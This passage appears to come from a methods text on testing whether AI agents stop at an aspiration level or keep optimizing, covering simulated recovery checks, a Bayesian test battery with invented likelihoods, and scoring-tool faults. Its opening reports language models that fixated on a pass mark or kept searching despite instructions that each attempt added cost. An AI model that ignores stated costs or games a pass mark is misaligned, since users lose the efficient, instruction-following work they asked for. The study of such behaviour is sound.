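A pass mark also gives the agent no reason to stop unless training penalizes extra work. Language models sometimes settle for meeting a stated pass mark and sometimes keep looking for a better result. In *SimulCost* (2026), models tuned physics simulations to meet a convergence criterion. Experts who read the logs found that in some runs the models treated convergence as the only thing that mattered and missed more efficient solutions. In other runs, the models met the criterion early but kept looking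 for an "optimal solution", although the instructions said that every attempt added to the cost.

To show how much the pass mark matters, a tester could train three copies of one network, all with the same small penalty for time. One would learn from a pass mark of 2.0, another from a pass mark of 2.5 and the third from the speed-up itself. The tester would then ask all three for the fastest program possible. If the first two stop just above their own pass marks on new programs and the third goes further, the first two have learned aspiration levels from their training.

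The level can also move during training. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) caps its networks' training targets slightly above what the agent has recently achieved, and one version updates the baseline for that cap with the averaging rule described earlier. A network trained this way would be well suited to checking the history test.

### Recovering a known rule from data

The tester then checks whether the analysis recovers the known agents' rule from the data they produced. Sandorf and colleagues did this for their satisficing model. They simulated groups of 1,000 people who each took the first option above a threshold and, if no option qualified, used a fallback rule such as choosing the best one. They combined nine menu sizes, from 2 to 50 options, with 21 thresholds, and repeated each of the 189 combinations 1,000 times.

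The model recovered moderate thresholds well, and did best overall with five or six options. With a very low threshold, everyone takes the first option, so any other low threshold fits equally well. With a very high one, no option is acceptable, so only the fallback rule affects the choice. The estimates for extremely high thresholds looked accurate only because the fitting procedure started from the true values and no other values fit better. A tester should start the fit from several wrong values.

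Modeling the simulated people as satisficers improved predictions surprisingly little. When the fallback rule was to choose the best option, the satisficing model raised the share of correctly predicted choices by at most 1.8% with two options and 7.6% with fifty, compared with a standard softmax model. When thresholds were low, the softmax model compensated by wrongly inferring a preference for whichever option came first.

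The same ambiguity appeared in real choices. Sandorf and colleagues had 518 people choose among nine wines, with the option of buying none. Adding a threshold to the softmax model improved its log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 186 units. But when the softmax model included a separate preference for each screen position, adding the threshold improved the fit by only 0.002 units. The data could not show whether people read from the left and stopped at a good wine or just favoured wines on the left. An analysis that passes its recovery check can still fail on real agents if the tester doesn't know their search order.

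### A full battery on one agent

The comparison set also lets researchers combine several tests. The likelihood of a result under an explanation is the share of known agents fitting that explanation that produce the result. The known agents should cover a range of settings fixed in advance, so that nobody can pick the best-fitting aspiration level afterwards. If none of 20 agents produces the result, a common correction is to set the likelihood to (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 5%, because a likelihood of zero would rule out the explanation whatever the other tests showed.

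Consider an invented agent that usually stops at about 80, with these results:

- **Stopping:** at the same step of the search, it stops in 17 of 20 runs when its best offer is just above 80 and in 3 of 20 when it is just below.
- **Choice variation:** it takes a 90 over an 80 in 54 of 100 choices, but never takes a 60 over a 90.
- **Stakes:** when every point above 80 earns four times as much, it still accepts 15 of 20 offers between 80 and 90.
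- **Capacity:** a larger model from the same family stops at 88.

The table gives invented likelihoods for these results. The last column assumes that all five explanations were equally probable at the start.

| Explanation | Stopping | Choice | Stakes | Capacity | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0448 | 76% |
| Noisy maximization | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | under 1% |
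| Priced stopping | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0108 | 18% |
| Fixed effort budget | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.0014 | 2% |
| Capability ceiling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0016 | 3% |

Priced stopping does fairly well on the choice test because an agent that is put off by the effort of examining a second program may also take the first good one.

After the first three tests, the probability of an aspiration level is 95%, and the odds favour it over priced stopping by 25 to 1. The capacity result is six times as likely under priced stopping, which cuts those odds to about 4 to 1. The larger model may just have learned a higher aspiration level, but the result's likelihood of 0.10 under an aspiration level already allows for that, so the tester can't use it as a reason to drop the result. A tester who initially thought priced stopping four times as probable as an aspiration level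 would now consider them about equally probable. The best next test is one where the two hypotheses predict very different results, such as raising the charge per draw.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the results are independent given the explanation. A single fault in the tool that scores programs for the agent could produce all three results that favour an aspiration level. If the tool never showed a score above 80, a priced stopper would stop at 80 because it could see nothing to gain by continuing. It would choose at random between an 80 and a 90 because both would be shown as 80. It would also ignore a higher reward for points above 80 because it would never see them.

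Even a small chance of such a fault matters. The likelihoods from the first three tests multiply to 0.448 for an aspiration level and 0.018 for priced stopping. If there is a 10% chance of the fault, and the fault makes a priced stopper as likely as a satisficer to give these results, the figure for priced stopping rises to 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.448 = 0.061. The odds in favor of an aspiration level after three tests then fall from 25 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If the capacity test used a different scoring tool, its result lowers the odds further, to 1.2 to 1.

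Repeating a test with the same faulty tool doesn't help. Three repetitions of the stakes test would seem to multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, but a single fault could explain all three results. The tester can check for this fault by scoring a program known to be worth 95, or by running the scripted priced stopper with the same tool as the unknown agent. When the reward above 80 quadruples, the script should continue until it reaches 90. If it still stops at 80, the problem is in the tool.
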